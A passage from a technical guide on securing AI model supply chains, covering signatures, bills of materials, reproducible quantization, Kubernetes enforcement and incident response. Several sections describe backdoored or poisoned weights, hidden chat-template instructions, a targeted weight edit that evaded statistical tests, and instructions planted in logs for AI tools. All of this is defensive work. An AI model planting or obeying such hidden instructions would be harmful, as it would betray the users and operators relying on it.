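The example company can start by listing its signing keys, with each key's algorithm, its expiry date and the programs that check it. Valsorda advises moving private certificate systems to ML-DSA, or to RSA-3072 or P-384 where that isn't possible yet. The company controls both the signing job and the servers that verify its models, so it can change those first. It should update the servers to accept the new signature before the pipeline starts using it, and remove the old key from their settings once every model in use has a new signature.

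## Recording how a model was made and checking the record

A valid signature on the example company's model proves that the company released those files, but not which base model it started from, which support records it used or which tools processed them. Companies keep two kinds of record of these details. A *bill of materials* lists what a product contains, in a form that a program can search. *Provenance* describes the process and inputs that produced the product.

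A company can search its bills of materials for every product that includes a package researchers have reported as malicious. If a model gives strange answers, the company can use the model's provenance records to find the job that made it and the data that went in. A bill of materials can be accurate but too vague to check. For example, "Llama 3.1 8B, converted with llama.cpp" correctly describes a quantized file, but nobody could repeat the conversion from that description.

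### SPDX and CycloneDX

The two main formats for bills of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX. Version 3 of SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has separate profiles (groups of fields) for AI models, datasets and builds. CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP, has covered models since version 1.5. The table compares SPDX 3.0 with CycloneDX 1.7, based on descriptions from the SPDX AI Working Group and OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*.

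| What to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A component of type `machine-learning-model` | An `ai_AIPackage` |
| Its exact version | A package address (`purl`) with a commit hash | `software_packageVersion` and a download location |
| File hashes | `hashes` on each component | `verifiedUsing` on each element |
| The model it came from | `pedigree`, with a list of `ancestors` | A `descendantOf` relationship |
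| Training data | A short description, or a link to a full dataset entry | A dataset entry with a `trainedOn` relationship |
| Settings | Named `properties` | `ai_hyperparameter`, a list of names and values |
| Test scores | `performanceMetrics`, with room for a margin of error | `ai_metric`, a list of names and values |
| The training process | `formulation`, which lists software, hardware and tasks | A free-text field, or the fields of the Build profile |
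| Licence | `licenses` | One declared and one concluded licence for every model |

SPDX separates the declared licence, which the publisher states, from the concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. The two can differ, and SPDX's AI profile requires both. This is useful for fine-tuned models because their publishers sometimes claim terms that the base model's licence doesn't allow.

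CycloneDX is better than SPDX at describing training. Its `formulation` section can list each task with its inputs, steps and outputs. In SPDX, the field *informationAboutTraining* accepts any text, so "fine-tuned on internal data" is as valid as a full account, and a program can't check either description. A company that uses SPDX could instead record the training job as a build. SPDX's Build profile has fields for the hash of the job's configuration, its parameters, its start and end times and the machine's environment variables.

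OWASP's guide recommends a CycloneDX property that gives the chat template's name, such as `ChatML`. An attacker can add hidden instructions to a template without changing its name, so in both formats the company should also list the template as a file with its own hash.

A record can follow the format and still be wrong. In one of the guide's examples, the model Qwen-7B scores 58.2 on a test, but the confidence interval, which should contain the score, runs from 94.28 to 95.72. A program that checks only field names and types would accept this record.

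Here is a short CycloneDX entry for `support-v12`, the folder that holds the company's quantized model and reviewed template. The words in capitals are placeholders for real hashes.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "support-v12",
      "components": [
        { "type": "file", "name": "support-v12.gguf",
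          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "GGUF-HASH" }] },
        { "type": "file", "name": "chat_template.jinja",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "TEMPLATE-HASH" }] }
      ],
      "pedigree": { "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "support-v12-full-precision",
        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "WEIGHTS-HASH" }],
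        "pedigree": { "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct@COMMIT"
        }] }
      }] },
      "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [{ "ref": "support-records" }]
      } }
    }
  },
  "components": [
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "support-records",
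      "name": "Support records snapshot",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "MANIFEST-HASH" }] }
  ]
}
```

The two nested `pedigree` entries list the model's history in reverse order. The company fine-tuned Meta's model, then quantized the resulting weights. The last entry identifies the dataset by its manifest. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only the format's name and version number at the top level, so a nearly empty file can also be valid.

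A company that chooses SPDX should use version 3.0 for now, because the first candidate for version 3.1 was released for testing in January and some of its features may change (SPDX, 2026). *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes new profiles for hardware, services and safety, and 76 types of relationship between parts, up from 59. Those additions matter more to a car maker than to the example company, which can choose the format that its customers' tools read.

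### Legal duties and government guidance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires most companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to draw up a bill of materials. The manufacturer has to list at least the components the product uses directly, in a common machine-readable format. Regulators can ask to see the list, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it.

The Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other duties, including the bill of materials, apply from 11 December 2027. The example company built its chatbot for its own staff, so it probably has no duties as a manufacturer. That would change if it sold the gateway and model as a product in the EU.

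Some companies got the malicious LiteLLM releases through an agent framework in March 2026. The legal minimum, a list of direct components, would have named the framework but not LiteLLM, so those companies could have searched their records and wrongly concluded that they were safe. A company's list should include every component named in its lock file, and a tool can generate that list automatically.

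Government guidance covers more than the EU AI Act does, but it is voluntary. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, in addition to those in an ordinary software bill of materials. They fall into seven groups: the record itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), expects that the guidance could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act.

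The G7 list includes details that companies often leave out, such as the sensitivity of each dataset, the model's predecessors, and whether the author made the record before, during or after the build. It also has separate entries for the record's author and the model's producer. A customer can therefore see whether the producer described its own model or an outsider worked out the contents later.

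The list has gaps, however. The model's hash may cover only the weights, which would leave the chat template unprotected. The list also has no element for quantization settings. The working group considered recording how independently an AI system can act, but left this out because countries may handle it differently. This is one of the first things a security team would want to know about an AIOps agent that can restart servers.

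In July 2026 the US agency CISA and its partners updated the general list for all software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), advises starting with that list and adding AI elements where they help. The G7 working group warns that a bill of materials does little for security unless the company connects it to tools that compare the listed parts with new vulnerability reports.

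### Auditing signed logs

All these records contain what the company says happened. The easiest way to check them is to have each job sign its inputs and outputs, then compare the entries.

In the example, the fine-tuning job signs the hashes of the base model, the dataset manifest, the training script and the finished weights. The quantization job signs the hashes of the weights it received and the file it produced. An auditor compares the hash of the weights that left the first job with the hash of those that entered the second. If they differ, someone changed the weights in between or the log is missing a step.

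This check exposes later edits and contradictions, but not false inputs that a job recorded from the start. A record can also be accurate even though the build was malicious, as with TanStack's packages. CoSAI argues that signed claims at least force attackers to compromise several parties, such as the training system and the signing service, to hide what they did. That holds only if different people control those systems. Outsiders can also add their own signed claims, so a customer's laboratory could publish its test results for the same model hash.

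### Why repeating a training run gives different weights

A stronger check is to repeat the work and compare the results. With training, this rarely gives identical weights, even when everyone is honest.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A GPU divides the enormous number of additions in a training step among thousands of threads. The threads may finish in a different order each time, and a different GPU model, number of GPUs or software version can also change the order of the additions. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so small differences can grow over thousands of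 steps.

Liu and Tsai measured a simpler case, a single pass over some text with no training steps to enlarge small differences. Some publishers quantize a model using a calibration file, which is made by running the model on sample text and adding up how much each weight matters. Liu and Tsai used the same weights, text and llama.cpp release as a publisher, but none of the 186 entries in their file exactly matched those in the published file. The typical difference was only 0.0055%.

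Training software usually has settings that force a fixed order, though they slow training down. With those settings, the example company may be able to repeat its own fine-tuning exactly on the same type of GPU. Nobody outside Meta can repeat Llama's original training, because Meta has not released the data, and the computing costs would be enormous anyway.

If repeating the training run produces weights that are close but not identical to the originals, the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept, and an attacker can hide changes within that allowance. Comparing test scores doesn't solve the problem, since a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one.

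### Hardware that attests what ran

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement about the program it ran. A customer who trusts the hardware doesn't have to repeat the work:

1. The hardware hashes the program before starting it.
2. The program hashes its inputs, such as the base weights, the dataset and the settings.
3. The program does its work while the hardware prevents other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing its memory.
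4. The program hashes the result, and the hardware signs the statement with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of a version they have approved.

This method also works for jobs that never produce the same bytes twice, because the customer compares records rather than repeated results. Liu and Tsai consider it a fallback for quantization methods that run on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ. They also mention Attestable Builds, a system that compiles ordinary programs this way so that users don't need to rebuild them.

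The method assumes that the isolation works, that nobody can forge the signed statement, and that someone has properly reviewed the approved program. Even then, the statement shows only that a certain program processed certain inputs. If the support records contained poisoned examples, the hardware would still produce a valid statement that the company had trained on them.

Training is harder to protect than compiling because most of the work happens on GPUs, so the protection has to cover the GPUs, the connections between them and every machine in the cluster. Encrypting the data on these connections slows training by an amount that depends on the job, so the company should time a short training run with and without the protection before committing to it.

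### Repeating a quantization

Quantization is much easier to repeat than training. It usually takes minutes on an ordinary processor, and in Liu and Tsai's tests the same program on the same machine produced the same file every time. The hard part is finding out which program and settings the publisher used.

None of the 198 popular GGUF repositories in their study recorded all of this, but many came close. For 148 of them (75%), the full-precision weights and any known calibration file were public. This figure is generous because the researchers accepted the parent model's weights for fine-tuned models. If the repository itself has to include a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111 (56%). Nineteen repositories named the llama.cpp release on their model page. None named the compiler, processor type or rounding setting used to build the quantization program.

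Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. All four belonged to bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. The table shows how many of each file's tensors matched exactly.

| File | x86, using the model page alone | x86, with the precision of each tensor | ARM, with the precisions but default rounding | ARM, with the precisions and matching rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
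| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 each | All | 193 | All |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | 252 | All |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 each | All | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | All 339 | All | All | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

The first missing detail was the precision of each tensor. A label such as `Q4_K_M` suggests a 4-bit file, but the publisher had kept some tensors at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8 bits. A checker can read each tensor's precision from the finished file's header. Liu and Tsai could not match any of the 0.8B model's 23 quantized versions from the labels alone, but they recreated all of them on x86 once they used the precisions in the headers.

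The second was the rounding setting. The x86 builds that matched used the right setting by default, but the ARM build did not. Even with the right setting, two 8-bit files differed in one tensor on ARM, because the two kinds of processor store blocks of zeros differently. The hashes don't match because the bytes differ, even though the numbers are equal.

Liu and Tsai tried six builds, but none produced a match for the published 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the quantization program to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Build details that would have been easy to record at the time can therefore be impossible to guess later.

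The matches also depended on the exact calibration file. When Liu and Tsai used a recomputed one, 141 of the 335 tensors in the 0.8B model's 4-bit version changed. Publishers therefore have to release the file itself, not just the text they made it from.

### How rounding changes the stored weights

The rounding setting controls how a program rounds when it calculates expressions such as a × b + c. The program can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both operations together and round once, which is called floating-point contraction.

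Calculating 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 with three significant digits shows the difference. The exact product is 5.6088. A program that rounds after each step rounds the product to 5.61 and gets 0.01, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0088. Real computers keep many more digits, so the results still differ, but by less.

For most 4-bit formats, the quantization program tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest total error. When two scales have almost the same error, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and the stored value of every weight in the block depends on that choice. For example, a weight of 0.0337 is stored as 3 with a scale of 0.01, but as 4 with a scale of 0.0096.

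Compilers for ARM usually combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction by default, but basic x86 processors have no such instruction. Building the program with `-ffp-contract=off` stopped this on both, and all four formats that Liu and Tsai compared then matched between the two processors. The setting had no measurable effect on the quality of the model they tested. A proposal to make it the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

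### Linking a quantized copy to the original

CoSAI recommends a separate signature for every quantized copy. The signature shows who is responsible for the copy, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a copy and lie about which weights it came from. To test whether a copy came from Meta's weights, someone has to quantize those weights again and compare the result with the copy. The comparison gives a clear answer only if all honest attempts produce the same file.

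Liu and Tsai therefore propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the job:

- the hash of the full-precision weights
- the precision chosen for each tensor
- the hash of the calibration file, if there was one
- the llama.cpp release, the compiler, the type of processor and the rounding setting
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

Independent rebuilders would repeat the job and publish signed results in a transparency log, so ordinary users would only need to look them up. If following the manifest can produce only one file, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy.

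None of the formats that Liu and Tsai examined, including CycloneDX, requires the calibration file or enough detail about the build environment. A proposed internet standard from August 2026 includes the hash of the quantization program, but someone with a different type of machine can't build an equivalent program from a hash. SLSA's provenance format has general fields that could hold the missing details, but publishers don't have to fill them in.

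The example company can keep such a manifest without waiting for a standard. It should build llama.cpp with contraction off and record how it did so, because this rounding setting is fixed when the quantization program is built and won't appear in the quantization job's log. It can then quantize the model on two machines and compare the tensors. The whole-file hashes may differ harmlessly because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's local path into the header. Using the same path on both machines avoids this.

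### What a matching copy can still hide

A perfect match proves that the publisher quantized the stated weights with the stated inputs. It says nothing about whether those inputs were safe.

The manifest identifies each input file but doesn't show whether it is safe. If an attacker prepared the original weights to misbehave only after quantization, quantizing them without tampering still produces the harmful model, and everyone who rebuilds it gets the same one. The same problem arises with a calibration file chosen to weaken certain behaviour, or a chat template with hidden instructions.

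When the files don't match, a checker might try to judge whether rounding or tampering caused the differences. In Liu and Tsai's tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a different rounding setting changed 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit file, mostly by tiny amounts. Randomly placed tampering changed each affected weight by about 20 times as much, so a statistical test could usually distinguish them. But a checker who didn't know how the publisher had built the program had to allow for more variation, and about two million altered weights could then go unnoticed.

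A targeted change was harder to detect. The researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers that represent one word. None of their three statistical measures detected the change, though an exact comparison would have.

### Checking only a sample

A checker could save work by recreating only some parts of the file, chosen at random. The 4-bit format stores weights in blocks of 256, so the example model has about N = 31.4 million blocks. Suppose an attacker has altered m of them and the checker recreates k. The chance of finding at least one altered block is

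P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^m

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. The approximation is easier to follow. Each altered block escapes the sample with probability 1 − k/N, and the attacker succeeds only if all m of them escape. Solving for k gives the number of blocks that the checker needs for a 95% chance of detection.

| Altered blocks | Blocks to check | Share of the model |
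|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 926,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 8.1 million | 26% |
| 1 | 29.8 million | 95% |

Sampling works well against widespread tampering but badly against small, precise changes. In the model from the "hot" example, the numbers for one word fit into six blocks, so the checker would have to recreate about 39% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding the change.

Sampling also saves less work than it appears to from the table. The publisher must supply a hash-tree proof of about 800 bytes per block, or 740 MB for 926,000 blocks. The checker also needs the original weights, and if the publisher released only an ordinary hash of them, the checker must download all 16 GB to verify that hash. Once the full weights are on disk, the checker can quantize the whole model again in minutes and check every block.

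## Enforcing the checks at deployment and responding to a compromise

The example company now has hashes, signatures and build records for its model. These stop an altered model only if a program checks the files against them and refuses to continue when a check fails. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* says the signing tools leave this step to the user, and a user in a hurry can skip it without noticing any difference.

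### Where to enforce a check

Suppose the company runs its gateway and model server on a Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, each holding one or more containers. Before Kubernetes accepts a new pod, a program called an admission controller can check whether the pod follows the company's rules.

| Place | What a check there can examine | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
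| Internal registry, when someone adds a model | Files, signature, build records and scan results | Later changes to the stored files, and models from elsewhere |
| Cluster admission, before a pod starts | The pod's description, including image digests | Model files that the pod downloads afterwards |
| Download | Every byte that arrives | Later changes to the copy on disk |
| Loading | The files that the model server is about to read | An attacker who controls the server |

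Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a registry gate that can allow, quarantine or block a model. In their example, a team wants to add an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing. Someone can then convert the model to a safe format or ask the publisher for a signature. If loading the model in a sandbox triggers unexpected network connections, the gate blocks it.

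Quarantine is useful because so many models have no signature, and a gate without it would have to accept or reject them all. Tan and colleagues haven't yet tested their design, so nobody knows how many harmless models it would delay.

Admission control works well for container images, because the pod's description can name an image by its digest. But it works badly for models that the pod fetches from cloud storage or Hugging Face, because the download starts after the admission controller has admitted the pod.

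### The Kubernetes delivery study

Kliukovkin measured three ways of getting a model to a pod in KServe, an open-source program for serving models on Kubernetes. With an image volume, the model is packaged as a container image, which Kubernetes attaches to the pod as a read-only folder. A "modelcar" runs the same image as an extra container beside the model server. With object storage, a helper program called the storage initializer downloads the model as loose files each time a pod starts.

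The July 2026 study used one rented machine with 32 GB of memory, which also ran the image registry and the file store so that network speed didn't affect the comparison. The test files were the size of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter. They contained a tiny working model padded with random data. Kliukovkin timed how long each pod took to make its first prediction. The table gives the median of ten runs, or five for the largest size. A later start is one on a machine that has already run the model.

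| Delivery method | 2 GB, first / later start | 14 GB, first / later start | 140 GB, first / later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 39 s / 12 s | 7.4 min / 11 s | 76 min / 12 s |
| Modelcar | 60 s / 15 s | 6.1 min / 15 s | 77 min / 16 s |
| Object storage | 40 s / 30 s | 2.3 min / 2.1 min | 39 min / 41 min |

Kubernetes keeps a packaged model on the machine, so later starts take seconds whatever the model's size. The first start is slow because the container software goes through all the data twice, first to write the package to disk and then to unpack it. An image volume has made up the lost time by the second start with the 140 GB model and by the fourth with the 14 GB model.

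These results cover a single machine and leave out the time it takes to load a real model onto a GPU. Kliukovkin also wrote KServe's image-volume feature, but published the test program and data so others can repeat the work.

Image volumes also have a security advantage because the pod's description identifies the model by its digest. Current admission tools need extra configuration to read that entry.

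The storage initializer is the natural place to check models kept in object storage, because it handles every byte. Hashing during the download added almost no time, as the section on hashes explained. Kliukovkin didn't time the signature check, but the time it takes doesn't grow with the size of the model. Even so, the study found that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, while users on this path still have to check them manually. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, and the project's developers were still reviewing the design when the study appeared.

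### The Sigstore model validation operator

Sigstore offers a tool that enforces model signatures on any Kubernetes cluster. It introduced the model validation operator in June 2025 as an early version under active development. The operator works in four steps:

1. An administrator writes a rule that gives the location of the model and its signature, the expected signer and the login provider.
2. A developer adds a label to the description of each pod that uses the model.
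3. When Kubernetes creates a pod with that label, the operator adds a small container that runs before the model server.
4. This container verifies the signature. If the check fails, the container stops with an error and the model server never starts.

The label is the weak point, because if a developer forgets it, the pod starts unchecked and no error appears. The company can close this gap with an admission rule that rejects any pod that uses the model folder but lacks the label. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes a similar default in its tool for container images, which checks only the parts of a cluster that have opted in. An administrator can reverse that setting so that the tool checks everything except named exclusions.

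Kliukovkin points out that the operator can't require one exact version of a model, so an old version with a valid signature would pass. Also, if the model server crashes, Kubernetes may restart only that container without repeating the checks that ran before it started. The server should therefore have read-only access to the model folder, and its own start-up script should verify the files again.

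Red Hat includes the operator in its Trusted Artifact Signer product. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50911* (5 August 2026) lists support for OpenShift versions 4.16 to 4.22, including clusters without an internet connection. The operator was still a technology preview, and Red Hat's *Technology previews* advises against using such features in production. For now, the example company can try the operator on a test cluster and rely on its start-up script in production.

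### A policy for the example system

The company should write its policy in plain words before turning it into settings, so that managers and auditors can read it too:

1. A server loads a model only if the workflow `release.yml`, on the main branch of the company's repository, signed it. The certificate must also name GitHub's token service.
2. The model's manifest hash must match the current version or the approved fallback version in the deployment settings.
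3. Signed build records must show that the company's own pipeline fine-tuned and quantized the model, starting from an approved base model and an approved snapshot of support records.
4. The model folder may contain one GGUF file and one reviewed chat template, and nothing else.
5. A model may enter production only if its latest scan is no more than 30 days old.
6. If the transparency log is unreachable, servers use the log proof in the signature file and their stored copy of Sigstore's public keys. New releases wait until the log is back.
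7. If the registry is unreachable, a server may load a local copy that passes the checks on signer, hash and files. If it has no such copy, it doesn't start.
8. A missing signature, an unreadable record or a crash of the checking program counts as a failed check.

The registry checks the build records and the scan once, when someone promotes a model. Servers check the signer, the hash and the list of files at every load, which takes a few seconds for a 5 GB model.

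The limit on the scan's age matters because scanners improve. A scan from June can't find a trick that researchers first described in November. Thirty days is a judgement call, and a company with automatic scanning could choose seven. An overdue scan shouldn't prevent a running model from restarting, since a broken scanner could then take down the whole service.

Kliukovkin also recommends the last rule, though it may seem harsh. An attacker who can replace a model in storage can also delete its signature, so a policy that allows missing signatures gives no protection against that attacker.

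### Refusing or warning

When a model fails KServe's proposed check, one mode refuses to start the server and the other starts it with a warning. Warnings help while a company introduces the policy, because some of its existing models probably have no signature. Kliukovkin describes the warning mode as a temporary stage that provides no security. The company could run it for two weeks, fix every model that causes a warning, and switch to refusal on a date set in advance.

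The main objection to refusing to load a model that fails verification is that anyone who can damage the stored model can stop new servers from starting. Kliukovkin accepts that risk. For a tool that drafts support replies, an hour-long outage does less harm than an hour of drafts from an altered model. A hospital might weigh this differently, but it could keep a verified fallback copy on every server instead of loading an unverified model.

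In Kubernetes, the `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens to a pod if the admission controller doesn't respond. `Ignore` lets the pod start unchecked, and `Fail` rejects it. Only cluster administrators should be able to change this setting or switch a team's checks from rejecting pods to issuing warnings.

#### Emergency exceptions

Sometimes the company will need to release a fix before every check is complete. An exception should name one manifest hash and the reason, require approval from two people, and expire automatically within 24 hours. It can postpone a scan or the longer behaviour tests, but it should never waive the signature and hash checks, which take only seconds. The expiry matters most, because an attacker may exploit even a brief relaxation of the rules, as happened to LiteLLM in October.

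#### Gradual release and rollback

A new model can pass every check and still behave badly, so the company should first give it a small share of the work. Suppose the gateway drafts 2,000 replies a day and the new model makes a serious mistake in one of every 200. If it writes 5% of the drafts for a day, there is a 39% chance that at least one contains the mistake. At 25%, the chance is 92%. Staff still have to recognise the mistake, and a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably not appear.

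If something goes wrong, the servers return to the fallback version, which must pass the same checks as any other model. The fallback should be the last version the company has good reason to trust, which isn't always the previous one. For example, if an intruder had access to the pipeline for a month, every model built during that month is suspect.

### The first 72 hours after a compromise

Suppose researchers report that a package in the company's fine-tuning job has been stealing credentials. The timeline below starts when the company learns of it. The hours are targets for a small company that has practised.

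| Hours | Task | The task is finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Put one person in charge, stop all releases and find the affected systems | The company has a list of machines, jobs and models |
| 1–2 | Copy the evidence and isolate the affected systems | They can't reach the internet or the model store |
| 2–4 | Revoke every exposed credential, then issue new ones | Every old credential fails when someone tries it |
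| 4–6 | Block the affected models and signing identities | A test server refuses them |
| 6–24 | Rebuild the software from known-good inputs and run the last trusted model | The new build passes all its checks |
| 24–72 | Retrain if necessary, and restore the service in stages | The new model has replaced the fallback |

Revoking credentials is more urgent than rebuilding, because attackers may test stolen passwords within hours, as they did after LiteLLM's October release. If personal data from the support records may have leaked, the company has 72 hours under EU law to notify the regulator, so it should call its lawyers on the first day.

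#### Finding the affected systems

A search of the bills of materials finds every product that contains the bad package. It doesn't find tools that ran during a build but aren't part of the product, such as the Trivy scanner that attackers compromised in March 2026. The company has to search its pipeline logs and build records to find those.

Publishers may give different exposure times for the same compromise. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) lists about three hours for the malicious Trivy program, 12 hours for the pipeline step that runs it and ten hours for two later container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) told Docker users to suspect anything they had downloaded under four image labels over more than three days. A company should use the longest period until it has evidence for a shorter one, and check its private mirror for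 leftover copies of the malicious files.

Pinning isn't a complete defence here either. According to GitHub, people who had pinned the Trivy step to a commit from before April 2025 got clean code, but that code fetched a second, malicious step by its version label. After its own compromise in March, the LiteLLM project published hashes of the releases it had audited and scripts for searching pipelines. Both save time, but a company should get them from a source the attacker couldn't have changed.

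#### Keeping the evidence

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends copying evidence, including the model's weights, before containing an attack. It also advises saving the model's answers along with the prompts and settings, because the same prompt may produce a different answer later. One person can preserve the evidence while another revokes credentials, so that neither task delays the other. Investigators who use an AI tool to read the logs should run it in isolation, because an attacker may have planted instructions in the logs.

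#### Replacing every credential at once

Aqua Security's incomplete replacement of its credentials in March 2026 may have let the attackers back into Trivy. According to GitHub's advisory, Aqua replaced the credentials over a few days and didn't revoke all the old ones at once. During that time, the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

An attack followed on 19 March, and Aqua reported containing it the same evening. Three days later, the attackers used separate credentials for Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, to publish two more malicious images. They also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

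The company should therefore stop its pipelines, revoke all the old credentials together, and only then create new ones from a clean machine. The revocation must cover accounts at outside services and login sessions that stay open after a password change. The pipelines will be down for an hour or two, which is much less harmful than a second attack.

#### Revoking signatures and identities

Keyless signing leaves no lasting certificate to revoke, so the company blocks the affected models by their manifest hashes. It can also move releases to a new workflow file, which changes the identity on future certificates, and configure the servers to reject the old identity. It then has to re-sign any older models it still trusts. If the company signs with a long-lived key instead, it has to replace the key and tell every user. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, two days after the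 malicious release, and switched to keyless signing in November.

Signing times can help to separate good releases from bad ones, but the cut-off should be the first known intrusion rather than the first known malicious release. GitHub's advisory shows users how to confirm that Trivy 0.69.2 dates from 1 March, before the attack of 19 March. However, the attackers had first broken in during late February, so the date alone doesn't prove that the version is safe. Aqua lists it as safe, and nobody has reported a problem with it.

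#### Rebuilding from known-good inputs

The company rebuilds on fresh machines with empty caches. It uses a lock file, scripts and a container image from before the intrusion, and checks the base model and support records against their manifests. It should identify all of these by hash. GitHub says its "immutable release" feature protected one version of the Trivy step, but Aqua noticed that GitHub also showed the "Immutable" badge beside the versions the attackers had altered.

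#### Deciding whether to retrain

The decision depends on what the malicious code could change, even if researchers have only seen it steal passwords.

| Where the malicious code ran | What to do with the model |
|---|---|
| On a machine that couldn't write to the training data or models | Keep it, after checking the manifests |
| In the test job, with read-only access to the model | Keep it, and repeat the tests |
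| In the quantization job | Quantize the full-precision weights again |
| In the fine-tuning job | Retrain from the approved base model |
| Where it could change the support records | Check or rebuild the snapshot, then retrain |

For the example company, retraining is the obvious choice in doubtful cases. A few hours on a rented GPU probably cost less than an investigation, and an investigation might still miss a backdoor. The decision is harder for a developer that has spent months training a large model, but it can resume from the last checkpoint whose manifest predates the intrusion and lose only the work done since that checkpoint.

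CoSAI recommends restoring the service in phases, monitoring it more closely than usual, and holding a review within one to two weeks.

### Testing the whole arrangement

An outsider, such as a customer's auditor, can learn more by trying to break the rules than by reading them. The tests below make harmless changes to a test cluster with the same settings as production.

| Test | Correct result |
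|---|---|
| Change one byte of the GGUF file | The server refuses to load it and alerts someone |
| Add an unsigned chat template to the folder | The same |
| Sign an altered model with a personal account | The same, although the signature is valid |
| Replace the model with a genuine older version | The same |
| Delete the signature | The same |
| Change the model on disk, then restart only the model server | The same |
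| Start a pod without the validation label | The cluster rejects it |
| Disconnect the log and the registry | Running servers continue, and new ones load only a verified local copy |
| Name a package and ask which systems and models it affected | The company produces a complete list within an hour |
| Replace all credentials in a drill, then try the old ones | Every old credential fails |
| Order a return to the fallback model | The fallback passes its checks and starts answering |

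The auditor should test whether the altered model answers a question, rather than rely on a log entry for a failed check. With the bug in version 1.0 of the signing tool, for example, a server could have loaded the model even though the check failed. The auditor should also confirm that an unaltered model loads, because a server that rejects every model would pass most of these tests.

CoSAI suggests discussing an attack scenario every three months and practising the technical steps. Tests with altered models are easy to automate, so the company can run them after every change to the cluster, the policy or the signing tool. The credential drill takes more work and interrupts the pipelines, but it's the best way to find a forgotten account that would let an attacker back in.
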